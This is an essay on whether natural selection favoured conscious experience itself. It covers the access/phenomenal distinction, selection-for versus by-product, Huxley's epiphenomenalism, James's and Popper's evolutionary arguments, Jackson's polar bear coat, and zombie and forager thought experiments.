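# Was Conscious Experience Itself Favoured by Natural Selection?

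## What would it mean for experience itself to be selected for?

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away, and the burn hurts. The word "pain" covers three parts of this event. The first is the detection of damage, in which nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and signal that tissue is in danger. These signals produce the second part, a state of the nervous system that draws the hand back, holds attention on the injury and leaves the person wary of stoves. Philosophers call this a functional state because they identify it by its causes and effects, without reference to how it feels. The third part is felt pain, the hurting itself.

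According to the hypothesis that natural selection favoured conscious experience, the way a burn feels made a difference to survival and reproduction, and feeling spread among animals because it did. This goes beyond the claim, which hardly anyone doubts, that it is useful to detect damage and to have a state that produces withdrawal and learning. The hypothesis also covers pleasure, hunger, the look of ripe fruit and anything else that feels some way to an animal. William James defended it in the nineteenth century, arguing that pleasures and pains match what helps and harms the body, and philosophers and biologists have debated it since. Some opponents think that feeling came along with useful brains without being useful itself. The dispute is partly about the history of animals and partly about what sort of thing experience is, so its vocabulary comes from both biology and philosophy.

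Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe an imaginary organism that has all the circuitry for registering tissue damage and jerking away from it, but feels nothing. A human version could cry out that a burn hurt and convince everyone nearby. They are wary of drawing conclusions from the example, because felt pain may be what teaches an animal to avoid the place where it was hurt. In that case, the unfeeling organism would pull back from a hot stove but fail to avoid it the next day. The hypothesis requires an effect like this, where the feeling, as well as the circuitry around it, influences behaviour and, through behaviour, survival.

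### Experience and access

Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for a subject to be in a state. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define it without circularity and instead gives examples, such as what it is like to see, to taste or to have a pain. He distinguishes it from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. When someone burns a hand, access consciousness lets them say which hand it is, work out that cold water would help and go to the tap, while phenomenal consciousness is how the hand feels to them.

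There is no special puzzle about what access is good for. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) observe in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that access contributes to the workings of the mind by definition, whereas nobody can establish the same for experience by definition alone.

Arguments for the usefulness of experience often slide from one to the other. Block's example is blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people with a region where they report seeing nothing, although some of them guess reliably about certain features of what is there. They do not use this information in reasoning or in deliberate action. Several writers inferred that experience must have the job of making information usable. But the patients lack access to the stimulus as well as experience of it, and Block's complaint is that the inference credits experience with an obvious function of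 access. (He thinks the reasoning is partly right all the same.)

Fitch and colleagues stress that the distinction between access and experience is conceptual. The two may turn out to be aspects of a single biological phenomenon. If so, a function for access might also be a function for experience, though showing this would need a separate argument.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

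Showing that creatures with experience had outbred creatures without it would not establish the hypothesis either, because a trait that merely accompanies a useful one also spreads. Elliott Sober (2010) illustrates this in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* with a child's toy, an example he first used in 1984. The toy contains several discs stacked one above another, each with smaller holes than the disc above. It also contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. If you turn the toy upside down and shake it until all the balls collect at one end, then set it upright and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

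If reaching the bottom counts as survival, there has been selection of green balls but not selection for being green. The holes let small balls through, and a small red ball would have dropped through with the green ones.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it have higher fitness on average than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection favoured the pumping, and the noise was a side effect. A trait can also spread without being selected for when one gene has two effects of which only one is useful (pleiotropy), or when a useless gene sits close to a useful one on a chromosome and spreads with it (hitchhiking).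 The hypothesis is that experience was selected for, as pumping was, while its opponents think experience is more like the noise.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected to the distinction. They argued that when two traits always occur in the same organisms, natural selection cannot favour one and not the other, because it has no mind to tell them apart. Sober replies that selection doesn't need a mind, because which trait causes the extra offspring is a fact about the organisms, just as it is a fact that the whisky and not the ice makes a drinker tipsy. Experiments can reveal such facts. Geneticists, for example, disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. One could similarly ask how animals would fare if their hearts pumped silently, or thumped without pumping.

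The matching experiment for experience would remove the feeling, leave the functional state exactly as it was, and count the offspring. No one knows how to do that, and it is not obvious that there is a separate feeling to remove. Size and colour are two properties of a ball, but felt pain and its functional state may be one property under two names. If they are, selection for the state is selection for the feeling, and the hypothesis is easy to establish. If they are two properties, its defenders need a reason to think that the feeling itself helped cause reproductive success.

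Selection for a trait requires rivals that lack it, and Sober defines these as the alternatives actually present in the population. The rivals of the first animals that felt pain were therefore their own unfeeling (or less feeling) relatives, not imaginary creatures identical to them in every other way. Those relatives may well have had simpler nervous systems too. Even with a perfect record of which animals outbred which, we might not be able to tell whether selection favoured the feeling or the functional state.

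Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, points out that the toy is misleading in one respect, because it works as a filter, whereas selection can occur without eliminating anyone. He describes a computer game in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, and none has died. The selection is for colour and not for size, which is the same for all the balls. Feeling could likewise have been favoured because it led to slightly more offspring over a long time.

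### Adaptations, by-products and accidents

In Sober's terms, a trait is an adaptation for a task if it evolved because it was selected for performing that task. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of the blink reflex, which is an adaptation for protecting the eye because it exists as a result of having protected the eyes of ancestral animals.

A by-product exists because it comes with some other trait that selection favoured. Robinson and colleagues give the examples of the blind spot, which exists because the fibres of the optic nerve leave the eye through a hole in the retina, and the navel, which remains from the umbilical cord. Biologists also call by-products spandrels, following Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). In architecture, spandrels are the curved surfaces between the arches under a dome. Artists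 have decorated them, but they exist because the arches leave gaps. A chance accident, by contrast, spreads by luck. Robinson and colleagues cite eye colour and blood type, which they say biologists believe have no adaptive value.

Traits can also change function. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noticed that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for features that are useful now, however they arose. They called later co-option "exaptation". Feathers, for example, may have spread because they kept animals warm and only later been used for flight. By-products can be co-opted too. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* mentions snails that brood their young in the umbilicus, a hollow in the shell.

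Experience might have begun as a by-product and later come to assist in complex decisions, a history that Mikhalevich (2025) sketches in *Consciousness at sea*. It could have taken on that role only if it had effects of its own. If selection then maintained or refined experience because of those effects, the hypothesis that experience was selected for would be true of its later history but not of its origin.

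Many accounts of why experience evolved rely on valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience, because an animal that can weigh the pleasant against the unpleasant may choose well. (Some authors also use the word for evaluations that an animal need not feel.) Mikhalevich also argues that even if valence is useful and animals always feel it, it does not follow that the feeling is useful. If every feather were blue through some quirk of development, every wing would be blue, but wings of another colour would fly just as well. A defender of the hypothesis has to show that feeling, unlike the blueness, contributes to the benefit.

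The by-product view also needs an argument, because calling experience a by-product would explain very little by itself. Mikhalevich, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, notes that a by-product explanation needs an account of why the useful trait was adaptive and of what ties the other trait to it.

All these are claims about history, and what a trait does now can differ from what it was selected for. Ostriches cannot fly, but their wing feathers descend from feathers that served for flight and, as Fitch and colleagues point out, may now help with temperature or display. The human appendix, according to Sterelny and Griffiths, is an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, make the same distinction for experience. Its psychological function is its causal role in the mind, while its evolutionary function consists of the fitness-increasing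 effects for which selection favoured it. An evolutionary function implies some causal role, but experience could do a great deal for people now without having spread for that reason. Laboratory work on living people and animals therefore provides direct evidence about the present role of experience, but further assumptions are needed to draw conclusions about its past role.

### Two things to explain

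People who ask whether evolution explains experience may be asking why there is experience at all, or why particular experiences go with particular situations, so that burns hurt and food tastes good to the hungry. The most discussed part of this second pattern is that harmful events mostly feel bad and beneficial ones mostly feel good. These links are called the hedonic correlations.

Explaining why experience exists would not by itself explain why feelings match what helps or harms an animal. Suppose that experience of any sort helps an animal combine information from different senses. That would be a reason for experience to spread, but it wouldn't explain why burns hurt, because a creature that felt pleasure on touching a stove and still pulled its hand away would benefit just as much. If we assume instead that animals already have many kinds of feeling and that feelings move them to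 act, we can explain the match, since animals that liked burns would leave fewer offspring, but we haven't explained why feeling exists.

Explaining how experience spread is different from explaining how it first appeared. Selection works on variants that already exist, so it cannot explain what the botanist Hugo de Vries, quoted by Luque, called "the arrival of the fittest". If some ancestral animal was the first to feel anything, selection might explain why its descendants took over, but not why its arrangement of nerve cells came with a feeling. That question is close to what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why the workings of a brain have a subjective side. There may be psychophysical laws, which link kinds of physical state to kinds of experience. If so, natural selection did not make them, any more than it made gravity.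 It could at most favour animals whose brain states fell under helpful laws.

In many disputes, people confuse these questions. For example, showing that the unpleasantness of pain suits its role may seem to explain why anything feels like something. A critic who says that evolution cannot explain consciousness may mean only that it cannot explain the psychophysical laws.

### What experience might be

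Physicalism is the view that experience is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, so two physically identical worlds would also contain the same experiences. Functionalism is the view that having an experience is being in the right kind of functional state. For a functionalist, felt pain is the state that damage typically causes and that typically leads to withdrawal, distress and learning. Many functionalists are also physicalists, because they think the systems in these states are physical.

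Dualists hold that experience is non-physical. Interactionism is the dualist view that experience affects the body, so that the felt pain helps to move the hand. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience but experience has no physical effects. The completeness of physics is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The exclusion argument uses this principle to challenge the idea that a non-physical feeling could contribute to a physical event such as the hand's movement.

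Epiphenomenalists have to deny that experience was selected for, because something without physical effects cannot cause anyone to leave more offspring. Those who think experience is an evolutionary by-product need not be epiphenomenalists, since by-products can have effects. The thump of the heart is a by-product, for example, but it can let a doctor hear a fault. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* also distinguishes epiphenomenalism from conscious inessentialism, the view that most behaviour does not require consciousness. Consciousness could be unnecessary for a behaviour and still affect it when present.

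In this literature, a zombie is an imagined creature that resembles a conscious one but has no experience. A physical zombie is a particle-for-particle duplicate of a conscious creature. A functional zombie shares only the functional states and might be made of something other than flesh. Block's zombies, which process information as people do, are functional zombies. Fitch and colleagues use a still weaker definition, which requires only that a zombie behave as a conscious being would. A physicalist must deny that physical zombies are possible but can accept that functional ones are, for instance by holding that experience depends on the brain's biological material. A functionalist must deny that either kind is possible.

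## Why did James and Popper think that evolution shows experience has effects?

In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's earliest supporters, gave a lecture in Belfast on René Descartes's claim that animals are machines and feel nothing. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) agreed that animals are machines but thought they probably do feel. He held that the nervous system produces their feelings, and that the feelings never influence the nervous system.

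Much of Huxley's evidence came from injured frogs. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and dabs acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes off the acid with the nearest foot. If the experimenter holds that foot, the frog uses the other one. Huxley was confident that the frog felt nothing below the cut, because people with severed spinal cords feel nothing below the injury. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain sits still until someone disturbs it, but it can swim, and it will jump around a book in its way. If someone slowly turns over the hand it is sitting on, it climbs carefully onto the other side.

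Huxley also described a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the head. Every few weeks the man passed into an abnormal state for fifteen to thirty hours, during which he dressed, ate and smoked as usual, but drank vinegar as readily as water and showed no pain when pricked with pins or given electric shocks. Once, while he was writing a letter in this state, his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet of paper. After signing his name on the last sheet, which was otherwise blank, the sergeant went back to the top and added corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that he could not prove the man was unconscious.

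Huxley reasoned that if nervous machinery can do so much without consciousness, it can probably do the rest. He compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which sounds while the engine works but doesn't affect its machinery. He thought the same was true of people. In his view, when someone decides to raise an arm, a brain state raises it, and the feeling of deciding is only a symbol of that state. He called people and animals "conscious automata". Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. According to *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019), the American philosopher and psychologist William James seems to have been the first to use the word "epiphenomenon" in this sense.

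The frog experiment does not fully support Huxley's conclusion. A frog without the front of its brain will starve rather than feed itself, so the operation does remove something important, but the experiment does not show whether the frog stops feeding because it has lost feeling or only because it has lost brain tissue. James added in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the reasoning can also run in the opposite direction. Some physiologists started from human beings, whose intelligent acts seem to depend on consciousness, and concluded that the spinal cord must be dimly conscious too.

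Huxley's allies also had a more philosophical reason, which was that they could not imagine how a feeling would move matter. One of them, Charles Mercier, asked his readers to picture the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James replied that since David Hume nobody has been able to picture how anything binds molecules together, so the difficulty is not peculiar to feelings. James had once leaned towards the automaton theory himself, and as a medical student in 1869 he began an essay in its favour, but he dropped it because he had no proof. Ten years later he thought that the theory of evolution supplied evidence against it.

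### Consciousness as an organ

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James argued that consciousness probably has a use, because it seems to have developed gradually among animals, as useful organs did. On Huxley's theory, consciousness has no effects and is a "mere supernumerary". Discovering what consciousness is useful for would be enough to refute that theory, since nothing can be useful without having effects.

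James suggested that consciousness steadies the brain. A frog without cerebral hemispheres croaks once each time you pinch it under the arms, while a frog with its whole brain might croak, leap, swell up or do nothing. Large brains let animals respond to very small differences in their surroundings, but James thought that this sensitivity would make a brain without consciousness as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compared the brain's responses to throws of dice and proposed that consciousness loads the dice, strengthening the responses that suit the animal's interests and holding back the others.

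James found some support for this in everyday life. Consciousness is agonisingly intense when someone hesitates before a dangerous leap, and it fades when an action becomes habitual. This is what one would expect if consciousness settled cases that the nervous system leaves open. He also mentioned that people and animals gradually recover abilities after brain injuries, as though something were noticing the errors and correcting them, but he warned in a footnote against relying on this too heavily.

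None of this is very strong evidence. A supporter of Huxley can agree that consciousness is most intense during hesitation, and explain this by saying that the brain is then doing something different that happens to produce more feeling. The proposal about dice also depends on the claim that a complicated brain would behave erratically without help. James conceded near the end of the 1879 article that better knowledge might show otherwise. If the brain can settle on useful responses by physical means, it doesn't need a separate consciousness to load the dice.

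Klein separates this general objection, which concerns all consciousness, from a narrower one about pleasures and pains. He notes that epiphenomenalists today generally grant that a consciousness without effects could not have been selected for, but deny that it therefore could not have evolved.

### Why suffocation is unpleasant

James's narrower objection starts from the fact that harms such as starvation, burns, wounds and poisoning feel bad, while beneficial acts such as eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had attributed this to natural selection, which would kill off any breed of animals that enjoyed what harmed them. James pointed out that Spencer's explanation works only if enjoyment affects what animals do. An animal that enjoyed suffocation would die within four or five minutes if the pleasure made it keep its head under water. But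 if pleasure has no effects, the animal could love suffocating, still come up for air, and leave as many offspring as any other. James could see no reason, if feelings have no effects, why burns should not feel thrilling and breathing feel agonising.

(The history is a little tangled. Writers often credit Spencer himself with the argument, as Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, reports. If they are right, it appeared in 1870, four years before the lecture it is supposed to refute.)

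James knew there were exceptions, such as the enjoyment many people get from being drunk, which does them no good. He replied that the exceptions involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He borrowed a remark from the physiologist Fick that if every river ran with alcohol, either people would all hate it or their nerves would have evolved to tolerate it. We should expect such exceptions if selection explains our pleasures and pains, because selection can shape an animal's feelings only about things that its ancestors met often enough for the feelings to matter.

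In a footnote, James considered how an automatist might explain the distress of suffocation. Ordinary breathing involves hardly any feeling, but holding one's breath soon becomes unbearable, and James accepted as a general law that blocked nervous impulses are unpleasant. The distress might then be only a symptom of the blockage. He answered that hunger and the need for sleep are not blocked movements, and that breathing may have become automatic over many generations under the guidance of feeling. The second answer relied on the inheritance of habits, which naturalists of the time widely accepted but biologists have since rejected. But the automatist's suggestion is also incomplete, because it does not explain why a blocked impulse feels bad rather than good.

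### Popper's argument and the polar bear's coat

Almost a century after James's article, the philosopher Karl Popper (1977) revived the general objection in *Epiphenomenalism*, a section of a book he wrote with the neuroscientist John Eccles. He argued that a Darwinian should treat the mind as something like a bodily organ, which evolved because it helps the organism to adapt. Pain might serve as a warning signal, and foresight lets an animal compare the likely results of several moves before it makes one. Epiphenomenalists have to say that when a man reads a book, the changes in his brain affect what he does next but his experience of reading does not. Popper objected that they cannot explain in Darwinian terms why such experience exists, and he thought this argument was decisive.

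Mørch (2017), in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, reconstructs it as a deduction, drawing on a version that Popper published in 1978. In the vocabulary of the previous section, it runs as follows:

1. Experience evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless.
3. Useless features do not evolve.
4. Therefore, epiphenomenalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but useless features do evolve. Mørch notes that the philosopher C. D. Broad anticipated this objection in 1925. The best-known example comes from Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). A polar bear's thick coat keeps it warm, but the coat is also heavy, which slows the bear down. Heavy coats evolved anyway because a coat could not be warm without being heavy, and the warmth helped the bear more than the weight hindered it. Darwin's theory therefore gives us reason to expect that an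 evolved trait either helps survival or is a by-product of something that does. Jackson proposed that experience is a by-product of useful brain processes, an idea that *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* later developed at length.

Seeing one thing regularly follow another is not enough to show that the first causes the second. Jackson gives the example of a film in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and the image of John Wayne's head jerks away. The first image seems to cause the second, but the film and projector cause both. A single process in the brain might likewise cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the withdrawal from it, even though many people find it obvious that the hurt makes them withdraw. The comparison shows that this is possible, but not that it happens.

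The coat differs from experience in at least two ways. First, its weight has effects, although bad ones, so selection could favour bears with lighter fur that was equally warm, whereas selection could not act on feelings that had no effects. Second, we understand why thick fur weighs more than thin fur, but nobody understands why a process in the brain should come with a feeling. Jackson admits that this connection is a mystery and expects it to remain one, since natural selection never favoured ancestors who could work out how brains produce feelings. Neither difference saves Popper's deduction, because it relies on the claim that useless features do not evolve, and the coat's weight is a useless feature that did.

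Popper might have done better with a more modest claim. One of the principles he listed in 1977 is that if natural selection is to account for experience, it must explain how experience helps animals survive. Jackson could accept that and reply that selection accounts for the brain processes, while experience simply comes with them. The same reply works against James's general objection.

### An inference to the best explanation

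The reply is much less effective against the argument from pleasures and pains. The brain process that pulls a hand off a stove would protect it just as well if the by-product were a delightful feeling. Jackson's bear example helps explain how a useless feeling could have spread, but James wanted to know why the feeling that accompanies this process is unpleasant rather than pleasant.

William Robinson, whom Klein counts among the recent defenders of epiphenomenalism, nevertheless considers James's argument formidable. (He is not the Robinson who wrote about spandrels with Maley and Piccinini.) Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, breaks it into steps, which one can paraphrase like this:

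1. What benefits us mostly feels pleasant, and what harms us mostly feels unpleasant.
2. If pleasant and unpleasant feelings made no difference to behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do make a difference to behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
4. So it is a better hypothesis that pleasures and pains have effects than that they have none.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. If a detective finds muddy footprints under a broken window, burglary can still be a good explanation even though someone could have left them for an innocent reason. Similarly, the fact that useless traits sometimes evolve does not refute James. His opponents need to show that a useless trait would be likely to have this particular pattern.

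The explanation in the third premise is Spencer's, and it works only if ancestral animals varied in what they enjoyed and their enjoyment affected what they did. If enjoyment had no effect on behaviour, animals that enjoyed burns would have avoided fire as well as the others did, and selection could not have eliminated them.

The argument is meant to explain why the harmful things that animals avoid also feel bad. Robinson distinguishes this match between benefit and feeling from the match between benefit and behaviour. Everyone can explain why animals mostly avoid what harms them, and epiphenomenalists can do so in terms of brains alone.

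The second premise is probably too strong. On Mørch's reading of James, epiphenomenalism is compatible with the hedonic correlations but gives us no reason to expect them. Under epiphenomenalism, pain might have been a by-product of the brain processes that cause avoidance, but it might equally have been a by-product of others. An epiphenomenalist could call the match a lucky accident, but it could have failed in so many ways. Pleasure and pain could have been reversed, for instance, or pain could have accompanied harmless things such as seeing colours while harmful things produced little feeling.

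Even if all of James's premises are true, other considerations might still favour epiphenomenalism, because he compares the two hypotheses on only one body of evidence. Besedin says epiphenomenalists give up the evolutionary importance of consciousness to preserve the causal closure of the physical world, which is close to what the previous section called the completeness of physics. Someone who is very confident of that principle, and who also thinks that experience is non-physical, may accept an unexplained match. The argument also does not favour interactionism over physicalism, since on both views pleasures and pains have effects.

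### Marks of selection

Klein shows that James knew a trait can evolve as a by-product, though he may seem to have forgotten it. In the *Principles* James explained several mental traits this way, including the love of music and the paralysing fear of heights. He gave two reasons for thinking that selection had not favoured the fear of heights. People differ enormously in how much they suffer from it, and it does them more obvious harm than good, since humans are well built for climbing and staying calm at a height would help them more than panicking.

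By these standards, Klein argues, the pleasures and pains that go with the body's basic needs look like products of selection. They form an inherited pattern that is much the same in everyone and corresponds systematically to brain states that register harm or benefit. Klein connects these features with complexity and precision, which biologists still treat as signs of adaptation. The pecten, a structure full of blood vessels in birds' eyes, is so complex that biologists believed it was an adaptation before they had a good idea of what it did. The triggerplant of Australia dabs pollen on visiting insects with a column that springs up when they land, and the column has to be just the right length and weight.

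Klein illustrates the complexity of pains with Grant Allen's *Physiological Aesthetics* (1877), which James had recommended. Allen catalogued pains in detail, from gallstones and frozen feet to bunions, chapped lips and the weariness that follows mental work. Almost anyone, anywhere, would rather have a hair pulled out than break a leg. This also illustrates what Klein calls quantitative precision, since worse damage generally hurts more. Feelings have qualitative precision as well. Dehydration produces thirst, low sodium produces a craving for salt, and walking on a sprained ankle produces its own kind of ache. Klein concludes that selection very probably shaped these feelings, which it could not have done if they had no effects.

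His case assumes that only selection could have produced such a pattern. An epiphenomenalist has a good reply, which is that by-products can inherit complexity and precision from whatever produces them. The shadow of a hand has five fingers because the hand has five. If regular laws connect brain states with feelings, a brain that responds to injuries in a finely graded way will produce finely graded feelings, and creatures with similar brains will have similar feelings. Selection would have shaped the brain's responses, and the pattern in the feelings would be a result of that.

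The shadow analogy is not a complete reply to James, however. There could have been laws under which a scratch was mildly pleasant and a broken leg was intensely pleasant, and the resulting pattern would have been just as complex, precise and universal as the one we have. The evidence against epiphenomenalism is therefore mainly that harmful things feel bad and beneficial things feel good, rather than that the pattern is so detailed. Robinson's version of the argument relies on this, and he doubts that selection would make the match very exact, because once a harmful thing is unpleasant enough for an animal to avoid it, the exact degree of unpleasantness brings little further advantage.

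An epiphenomenalist can propose laws to explain why harmful things tend to feel unpleasant and beneficial things pleasant. Perhaps any brain state that makes an animal avoid something produces an unpleasant feeling, and any brain state that makes it pursue something produces a pleasant one. Selection would then favour animals whose brains made them avoid fire, and burns would hurt as a result, even though the pain had no effect. But if feelings have no effects, a law that linked avoidance to pleasure would have served animals equally well, and Mørch remarks that the proposed laws seem as improbable as the match they were supposed to explain. Epiphenomenalists still have to explain why those laws hold or explain the match some other way. Their alternative, according to Robinson, is to cast doubt on whether views that give feelings an effect on behaviour can explain it any better.

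## Could evolution have produced the same behaviour without experience?

Someone who rejects epiphenomenalism can still doubt that selection favoured experience. Even if the pain of a burn makes people pull their hands away from stoves, an animal with heat sensors connected to its muscles and no feelings might have pulled away just as fast. If the same is true of everything else that experience does, it is hard to see what advantage animals with experience could have had over animals without it.

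Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend a strong version of conscious inessentialism, on which a creature could in principle perform any intelligent activity without experience, even one that people always perform with it. They answer several accounts of why experience evolved by describing, for each, a mechanism that could do the same job without feeling. In reply to the suggestion that lust is useful because it makes animals want to mate, they discuss the male luna moth, which will fly for miles towards a female after picking up her scent. They see no reason why a smell that aroused lust would guide him better than a chemical sensor that produced no feeling.

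They treat pain the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked why pains have to hurt so much, when something like a loud bell in the mind's ear might have raised the alarm. Flanagan and Polger ask why an animal could not simply have built-in sensors for heat and imminent bleeding, connected to the right movements. They also argue that learning about dangers an animal's ancestors never met may not require feeling, since people learn many things without awareness and computers learn too.

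Some of these tasks, such as a moth following a scent, are much simpler than a person deciding whom to marry. Flanagan and Polger suspect that experience does help people learn and influences what they do. Their examples concern only how we might have worked, and they point out that human intelligence might require experience even if intelligence in general does not.

### What selection can act on

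In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini turn this thought into an argument about selection. Natural selection, they say, is indifferent to what happens inside an organism, because only the external effects matter. One can put their argument like this:

1. An unconscious organism could have performed every biological function that conscious organisms perform.
2. Selection cannot favour a property that makes no difference to biological function.
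3. So selection did not favour experience, which must be a by-product or an accident.

They present this as a consequence of a common intuition about the mind, and they allow that experience may turn out to be an adaptation. But the argument has a gap even if the intuition is correct. The first premise is about what some other organism could have done, while the second is about properties that actually make no difference. Nichols and Grantham (2000) point out in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* that people who lose the use of their hands can learn to grasp things with their toes, and this is no reason to doubt that thumbs evolved for grasping. Likewise, experience could make a great difference to the animals that have it even if something else could have done its job.

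*Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* distinguishes two versions of adaptationism, the view that experience evolved because it served some biological function. Strong adaptationists hold that some mental processes require experience in any creature. Weak adaptationists hold only that these processes require experience in the kinds of organism that evolved on Earth. The paper compares experience to DNA. Organisms on Earth cannot copy themselves without DNA, and it has an important biological role here even though machines or alien organisms might use some other genetic mechanism.

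Robinson, Maley and Piccinini think that weak adaptationists have to admit that evolution could instead have produced creatures that were our mental equals but felt nothing. They suggest that once we admit experience was dispensable, we might as well explore the possibility that it adds nothing to our mental powers.

This is not much of an objection to weak adaptationism, though it may disappoint people who hoped that experience gives us abilities no unfeeling creature could have. Selection can have favoured experience even if things could have gone differently, just as DNA is not superfluous because we can think of an alternative to it. The two versions also call for different evidence. A single unfeeling system that performed the process in question would refute the strong claim, whereas the weak claim depends on how the brains of real animals work.

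### Two foragers

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini illustrate their argument with two outwardly identical foraging strategies that result from different computations in the brain. They say selection would favour neither over the other. In a footnote, they assume the two are equivalent in every respect that matters to selection, including energy use. Some arithmetic shows how much their argument depends on this assumption.

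Imagine a population of small animals that search for seeds. Some have a brain design that comes with felt hunger. The others have a design that produces exactly the same searching without any feeling. To keep the genetics simple, suppose the animals are haploid, meaning each carries one copy of every gene, and each inherits its design from a single parent. At the start, 1% of them are conscious.

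If the two designs need the same resources to run, both kinds of animal leave the same number of offspring on average, and their shares of the population change only by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Under drift alone, the probability that a variant will eventually take over equals its current share. The conscious design therefore has one chance in a hundred of spreading to every animal and will most likely die out.

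Suppose the conscious design uses slightly less energy, so that conscious animals leave 1% more offspring than unconscious ones. If the ratio of conscious to unconscious animals starts at 1 to 99, it grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Conscious animals make up 99% of the population when the ratio reaches 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times its starting value and takes about 920 generations. If the animals breed once a year, this takes less than a thousand years. The calculation ignores chance, which could still eliminate the conscious design while it was rare. If the unconscious design used less energy and gave the same 1% advantage, conscious animals would fall from 99% of the population to 1% just as quickly.

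Selection can favour one way of performing a function over another even when both produce the same behaviour, because brains also differ in how much energy they use, how long they take to grow, how much they weigh and how often they go wrong. A conscious design and an unconscious one are unlikely to match exactly on all of these. The claim that only external effects matter to selection is true if those effects include these differences, but then two designs that produce identical behaviour may not be equally fit.

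The conscious foragers would succeed because they use less energy, which would not prove that selection favoured experience itself. If the feeling of hunger is what saves the energy, perhaps because one feeling replaces many separate circuits, then there was selection for the feeling too. But the more efficient wiring might just happen to come with a feeling, which would then have spread as greenness did in Sober's toy.

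The example also assumes that rivals without experience existed. Flanagan and Polger ask whether there were ever zombie hominids that lost the struggle to survive and, if not, why not. According to Fitch and colleagues, conscious processing need only have worked better, on average and in the long run, than unconscious variants of the same kind of processing for selection to have favoured experience.

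*Why Are We Conscious?* (Bidner and Francois, 2025) presents an economic model in which consciousness can emerge even though it has no effect on production, because it helps individuals secure desirable partners. The model uses a formal notion of consciousness, which leaves open whether a creature that felt nothing could play the same social role.

### Could zombies invent the word "dream"?

Unlike the foragers, people talk about their experiences. The philosopher Todd Moody argued in 1994 that an unconscious species could be recognised by its lack of such talk. He imagined a planet much like ours inhabited by zombies, who feel nothing. He conceded that a zombie who grew up among human beings could pick up words such as "dream" from them, but argued that zombies on their own planet would never invent such words because they would have no experiences to talk about.

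Flanagan and Polger reply with a story about how zombies might come to use words such as "seeing" and "dreams". Zombies who noticed one another bumping into trees could invent a warning that made the hearer turn round, and they could call having one's eyes pointed in the right direction "seeing". Their speech centres might remain active while they recharged at night, producing stories about, for example, climbing a tree with a friend. In the morning they would report these stories and call them "dreams". A zombie philosopher might wonder whether other zombies' "dreams" came about in the same way as her own.

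Flanagan and Polger offer the story only to show that such a planet is possible. They agree that it is "implausible to the extreme" that zombies would develop this vocabulary. That matters because an evolutionary explanation depends on what was likely to happen. If creatures that felt nothing would probably not talk about feelings as we do, then our talk is some evidence that experience affects what we say. It is much weaker evidence that experience helped anyone survive, since experience could change what people say without changing how many children they have.

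### Experience as a by-product or an accident

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has written that we can take it for granted that consciousness evolved because it confers an advantage. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* calls this a fallacy and sets out an alternative, the by-product or accident view, in which complex brains helped animals survive and experience either came along with such brains or spread by luck. In an earlier paper, *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, Polger and Flanagan (2002) discuss the possibility that some kinds of experience, such as dreams, are not adaptations, and argue that the consequences for the causal power of consciousness are less serious than people have supposed. They find no credible account of experience as an adaptation, but still think we should assume that selection favoured it until there is evidence against it.

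Robinson, Maley and Piccinini propose three criteria for by-products, so that the term doesn't become a label for anything biologists have failed to explain. One is that a long-lasting by-product cannot be too harmful. They imagine a species with useful horns whose bright white colour makes the animals easier for predators to see. Selection would eventually remove the white if the horns could be another colour, but if the species can only grow white horns, the colour will last as long as the horns do more good than the colour does harm. Experience meets this criterion, because it seems to have existed for a long time and there is no evidence that it does enough harm for selection to remove it.

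Another criterion is that the trait should not have both an obvious use and a plausible route by which selection could have produced it. They think experience has neither, since every proposal about its use or origin remains contested. They also want at least a hypothesis about what the trait is a by-product of. For experience, they suggest a law of nature under which any large enough number of tightly connected processing devices, or any powerful enough information processor, is conscious. Experience would then always accompany such processing but add nothing to it.

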